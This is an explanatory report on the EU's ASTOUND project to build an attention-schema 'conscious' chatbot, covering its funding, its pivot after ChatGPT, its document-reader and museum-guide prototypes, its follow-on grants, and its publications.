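The most exact figure for ASTOUND's funding is the €3,330,898 that the European Innovation Council recommended when it selected the project. The council later rounded the EU contribution to €3.3 million on its project page, *ASTOUND*. Becchio's laboratory credits the money to Horizon 2020, the EU's previous research programme, on UKE's *ASTOUND* page, but the call belonged to Horizon Europe.

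ASTOUND's grant was the second smallest of the eight for Awareness Inside, larger only than SUSTAIN's €2.55 million, and somewhat below the €3.7 million average that Engineers Ireland reported for the whole call. But ASTOUND planned to finish in 36 months, while six of the other seven projects had 42 or 48. It therefore received about €92,500 per planned month, more than any other project except SymAware, which received about €110,600. The eight recommended grants total about €29.4 million, more than the roughly €26 million the European Innovation Council had first set aside for each theme.

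The grant may differ from the project's total cost. The EU had offered to cover 100% of eligible costs, so the two should be close, but the total would also include the costs of any partner that funded its own participation.

The European Innovation Council's list of winners and project page give only the total, not each partner's share. CORDIS has a field for each participant's "net" contribution, which is what the participant receives after subtracting any money for an organisation linked to it. Team size and the coordinator role are not reliable guides to the split. Eleven of the sixteen people in the kick-off photograph came from UPM, but the meeting was in Madrid, and professors who spend a few hours a week on a project cost it much less than full-time engineers. A coordinator receives the EU's payments for the whole group and passes most of them on.

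Indeep AI later won a €2.5 million EIC Transition grant, according to the European Innovation Council's *Indeep Artificial Intelligence* page. This grant was separate from the €3.3 million.

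## What happened between the start in December 2022 and the follow-on grants of 2026?

ASTOUND officially began on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The partners had written their proposal more than a year earlier, when fluent conversation with a machine on almost any subject was still rare. When they met in Madrid on 19 December, ChatGPT had already made such conversation widely available.

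At first the partners carried on as planned. Twenty-three people attended the design meeting on 18 January 2023, and 20 attended the next one on 22 February, where the partners set up separate groups for ethics and for the chatbot (ASTOUND, 2023). By then the project had a logo, a blue "sphere of consciousness" with the subtitle "Conscious AI". D'Haro explained in *ASTOUND LOGO* (2023) that the subtitle was there to help outsiders understand the project.

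The first reporting year ended on 30 November 2023. By then the partners had proposed a way to add an attention schema to a transformer, collected dialogues about works of art, and tested theory of mind in people and language models. They had not yet put a schema into a chatbot, so they could not test their central hypothesis. The Turing-Graziano test and the Hamburg comparison of a "conscious" chatbot with an ordinary one were still plans.

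### How ChatGPT changed the plan

In their first-year report on CORDIS, the partners wrote that ChatGPT and similar models had created a new paradigm for dialogue research. They responded by working on new problems, including common sense, ethical values, memorability and the use of pictures and sound alongside text.

This was a reasonable choice for a dialogue laboratory, but the new models also weakened the case for an attention schema. The applicants had argued that deep learning would not reach human-level intelligence without consciousness. ChatGPT could already change its register on request and stay on topic for many turns, although nobody had deliberately given it a schema. A schema would now have to improve a much stronger chatbot, so the "unambiguous" gain the partners had predicted would be harder to achieve.

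Adding a schema to a transformer also posed a practical problem, because it means changing how the network computes attention. Companies such as OpenAI let outsiders send text to their best models and get replies, but not change the networks themselves. Researchers can modify models whose weights are public, such as Meta's LLaMA2, but in 2023 these were generally weaker.

The European Innovation Council says the architecture's design was completed in January 2024. It describes the design as a way to integrate the theory's principles into large language models but gives no technical details. The design may be related to the module that Saxena and colleagues, including Manzi, published in 2025, though they had not tried that module on a large language model.

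In May 2024 the partners turned to applications and began developing "contextually aware" tools to make communication between people and AI easier to understand. They later said the council's support had let them "pivot fast when LLMs reshaped the field".

### The theory-of-mind study

The same month, *Nature Human Behaviour* published the theory of mind study led from Hamburg. Strachan and colleagues compared GPT models and LLaMA2 with 1,907 people. Only about 50 people took each of the five main tests, so most of the others presumably took part in follow-up experiments.

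The language models reasoned much as people do on several of the tasks, but also had biases of their own. The GPT models were "hyperconservative", meaning that they were less likely than people to reach a definite conclusion without enough evidence.

A story about a social blunder can show the difference. Suppose a visitor tells a friend that the curtains the friend has just bought are horrible. Most readers assume the visitor didn't know they were new. The story doesn't confirm this, so a cautious model may answer that it is impossible to tell. That answer would be marked wrong even if the model had identified the more likely explanation.

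This finding is useful for designers of social chatbots, because a program that will not guess what its user knows can seem obtuse even when it can guess well. The remedy might be to make it more willing to commit to an answer, rather than to give it a better model of minds. But the study tested models from 2023, which their makers have since replaced several times, and newer ones may not share the habit. The researchers had not added an attention schema to any of the models, so the study did not test attention schema theory, but it gave ASTOUND a baseline against which to compare its own chatbot.

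### DIALOGIC, the document reader

Indeep AI released the project's first prototype, DIALOGIC, in December 2024. It helps people understand complicated documents, whereas the original plan was for an empathetic conversational partner.

The system combines three parts, according to the company's later grant record on CORDIS. One checks a text against the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant, clear and suitably informative. For example, an insurance policy that hides an important exclusion in a footnote might fail on clarity. A theory-of-mind module then adapts the explanation to the reader, and an online editor lets several people revise the text together. Indeep AI also proposed a new file format that would store a document's meaning and structure, and data on how readers used it.

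The company reports that pilots with the insurer AXA and with ACB brokers produced a 30% increase in comprehension, 40% fewer complaints and 25% lower support costs. In the available record, it does not explain how many people took part, how it measured comprehension or what it compared the figures with. Establishing a drop in complaints would normally require real customers to use the product for some time. Yet on its page about the company, the European Innovation Council lists only "preliminary pilot tests" for the first half of 2025, and "structured impact pilots" for 2026 and 2027. The percentages are best treated as early and unverified.

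Indeep AI also describes ASTOUND's document system as peer-reviewed and cites the theory-of-mind study. This is misleading because the reviewers assessed an experiment on models from OpenAI and Meta, and the study provides no evidence that DIALOGIC helps anyone understand an insurance policy. The company also calls the product "patent-protected", which must refer to the future, since its timeline lists the first patent in early 2027.

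### ASSIST-AI, the museum guide

UPM's prototype stayed closer to conversation. The university's researchers had been working on art since the first year, and in 2024 they published their collection of synthetic dialogues, which a language model had generated. Indeep AI then won an EIC Booster grant, a small follow-on award for finding practical uses, and led a project called ASSIST with UPM to try the technology in tourism. According to their report on CORDIS, the two organisations generated over 6,000 more synthetic dialogues for different kinds of museum visitor and had both people and AI programs evaluate them.

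The resulting guide, ASSIST-AI, came out in May 2025. Guragain, Bellver Soler and colleagues describe it in *A Personalized, Multimodal AI Assistant for Enhancing Museum Visitor Experience*. A visitor first fills in a form with their name, country, age group, knowledge of art and available time. The program turns the answers into a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the language model. A Spanish teenager might get casual language and contemporary references, while a retired expert from England gets several paragraphs on historical context.

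The visitor can then type, speak or upload a photograph. To identify a work in a photograph, the program finds the object in the image, searches a database for similar pictures and compares finer details to choose the best match. It then retrieves information about the work from a database that UPM built from museum websites and audio guides, and the language model uses this information to write an answer. This database has 3,418 entries with 4,913 links between them, but the team used only 20 well-known works for the demonstration, ten from each of two Spanish museums. A smaller selection was easier to check and reduced the risk of invented answers.

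Attention schema theory was "a guiding cognitive framework" for this design. The researchers treated the visitor's profile, the selected artwork and the conversation so far as clues to what the visitor was aware of. They did not try to simulate self-awareness or full control of attention, and they left continuous adaptation to shifts in attention for later.

I don't think this amounts to an attention schema in Graziano's sense. His schema tracks attention as it moves and predicts what it will do next, whereas the guide relies mainly on a form completed at the start and the artwork the visitor has chosen. A designer who had never heard of the theory could have written the same instructions for that teenager. The guide also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial Google model that UPM used through an online service, so the team couldn't build a schema into the model's attention layers.

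That makes it somewhat surprising that CORDIS's *Aware Systems for Smart Interactive muSeums and arT* describes its one deliverable as a demo of an "AST-chatbot fine-tuned to the tourism sector". UPM did fine-tune a model, meaning it trained an existing model further on specialised material. But finding good settings took longer than expected, and the new model did not consistently outperform commercial ones.

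The guide addresses some of the ethical risks that the team listed in 2023. It warns visitors at the start of each session that they are talking to an AI that can make mistakes, and a separate program screens questions and answers. But it also uses the visitor's profile to recommend products from the museum shop, a mild form of the persuasion that had worried the team.

There is little evidence of how well the system works. *ASSIST*, by Ramos-Varela, Guragain and colleagues, states in its abstract that the system identified artworks with 92% accuracy, but the accuracy column in its results table is blank. It also reports better visitor experience and knowledge retention from an evaluation with 30 participants. That evaluation was a focus group on 12 June 2025, where participants watched a presentation and videos of the prototype and then gave their opinions. Ten of the 30 were project experts,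 and the researchers acknowledge that they had not yet deployed the system with real users. The focus group could show that museum managers liked the idea, which is valuable for a commercial project, but not that any visitor learned or remembered more.

### The end date and the follow-on grants

ASTOUND should have ended on 30 November 2025, since the European Innovation Council listed it for 36 months. The actual end date is unconfirmed, because the council gives none in its timeline and the partners' public progress report covers only the first year. Guragain and colleagues wrote of a "final phase" still to come after June 2025, which fits the planned date. Papers credited to the project continued to appear in 2026, but papers often come out after a grant ends, so this does not point to an extension.

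The sources also differ slightly on when ASSIST ended. CORDIS gives a reporting period of 1 February to 30 June 2025 and a length of five months, while the European Innovation Council's timeline runs to July. June is probably right, because the CORDIS dates are more precise and match the stated length. During the project, the partners consulted 35 museum professionals and estimated the market they could serve at €2.3 billion.

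In September 2025 ASTOUND's partners applied for two EIC Transition grants, Indeep AI to develop DIALOGIC and UPM for a project called AIDA. The call received 611 proposals by its 17 September deadline, the most ever, according to the European Innovation Council's *A record number of proposals submitted for the EIC Transition call* (2025).

DIALOGIC won funding in January 2026. It was one of 40 successful proposals, about 6.5% of the total, according to the European Innovation Council's *EIC selects 40 new Transition projects* (2026). AIDA received a Seal of Excellence, which the council gave to 228 proposals it judged worthy of funding but could not afford. With the seal, the council provides no money but recommends the project to other European, national and regional funders.

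Indeep AI's award is worth €2.5 million, the maximum for a Transition grant. The council lists an "EU contribution" of €5.8 million for the company's project but does not explain the figure. It probably added the €3.3 million for ASTOUND, since the two amounts total exactly €5.8 million. If so, the figure could be misread as the company's own funding. The €3.3 million paid for all of ASTOUND's funded partners, and Indeep AI received only part of it.

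The council expected the winning projects to start in May or June 2026. Indeep AI plans to test DIALOGIC in the insurance industry until the end of 2027 and then apply to the EIC Accelerator in 2028, so it hopes to get funding from all three of the council's main schemes.

### From "consciousness" to "awareness-inspired"

The project's language changed along with its products. In the original objective on CORDIS, the applicants promised to "establish consciousness in machines". A year later, the partners wrote "artificial consciousness" in the equivalent sentence. The correction was small but sensible, given how narrowly they defined the term.

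When they turned to tourism, they described the technology in different words. ASTOUND's announcement, *Awarded an EIC Booster Grant*, refers to "contextually aware AI chatbots" and "artificial awareness", and mentions consciousness only in the project's title. In their objective for ASSIST on CORDIS, the applicants repeated the 2021 applicants' argument about human-level intelligence almost word for word, but replaced "consciousness" with "a sort of 'artificial awareness'". In the next sentence, however, they described ASTOUND as still working to establish consciousness in machines.

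The European Innovation Council now calls the work "awareness-inspired AI" and lists it in *Impact 2025* under the tagline "Awareness-driven intelligence for virtual agents". In the objective for DIALOGIC, Indeep AI mentions neither consciousness nor the attention schema. It says ASTOUND delivered a "cognitive robotics platform" for analysing documents, although neither prototype is a robot.

The change was gradual, and the partners were already calling their planned chatbot "contextually-aware" in the first-year report. None of them has publicly explained the change. Commercial caution is one plausible reason, since an insurer may not want to buy a document reader described as conscious. The new wording is also more accurate. Guragain and colleagues state that attention schema theory, applied to machines, "does not claim to create real consciousness". But "contextually aware" can describe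 any program that takes account of its user and situation, so a product can fit the description without containing an attention schema.

### What the researchers published

The list of publications on CORDIS has grown by three since January 2026, and all three additions concern ethics, law or philosophy. Sorted by their titles, the fifty fall roughly into these groups:

| Subject | Publications |
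|---|---|
| Dialogue systems and ways to evaluate them | 14 |
| Speech, sound, images, video and smell | 13 |
| Hand movements, sign language and Parkinson's disease | 8 |
| Art and museums | 6 |
| Ethics, bias, law and philosophy | 6 |
| Awareness, theory of mind and the attention schema | 3 |

Some papers could go in more than one group, but moving them would not change the overall picture. The last row consists of the joint paper on awareness in robotics, the preprint of the theory-of-mind study, and the Montreal paper on attention schemas. Much of the rest is relevant to building a better chatbot. For instance, a museum guide needs speech recognition, and recognising emotion in a voice could help a program respond with more empathy. Still, most of this research could have gone ahead in the same form if Graziano had never proposed the theory.

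None of the fifty titles mentions a comparison between a chatbot with an attention schema and an otherwise identical one without it, and neither of the two papers on the museum guide contains one. The nearest equivalent is the experiment by Saxena and colleagues, which did not involve conversation.

Some researchers still want to build the missing mechanism. b2match's February 2026 request for research cooperation, *New mechanisms for controllability and attention understanding in AI systems*, proposes to build on ASTOUND by making attention in existing transformers "an explicit, modellable, and steerable process". The system would have two levels, one of which would predict and regulate the other's attention. ASTOUND's partners had set out to build something close to this in 2022, and the request presents it as work for a future project.
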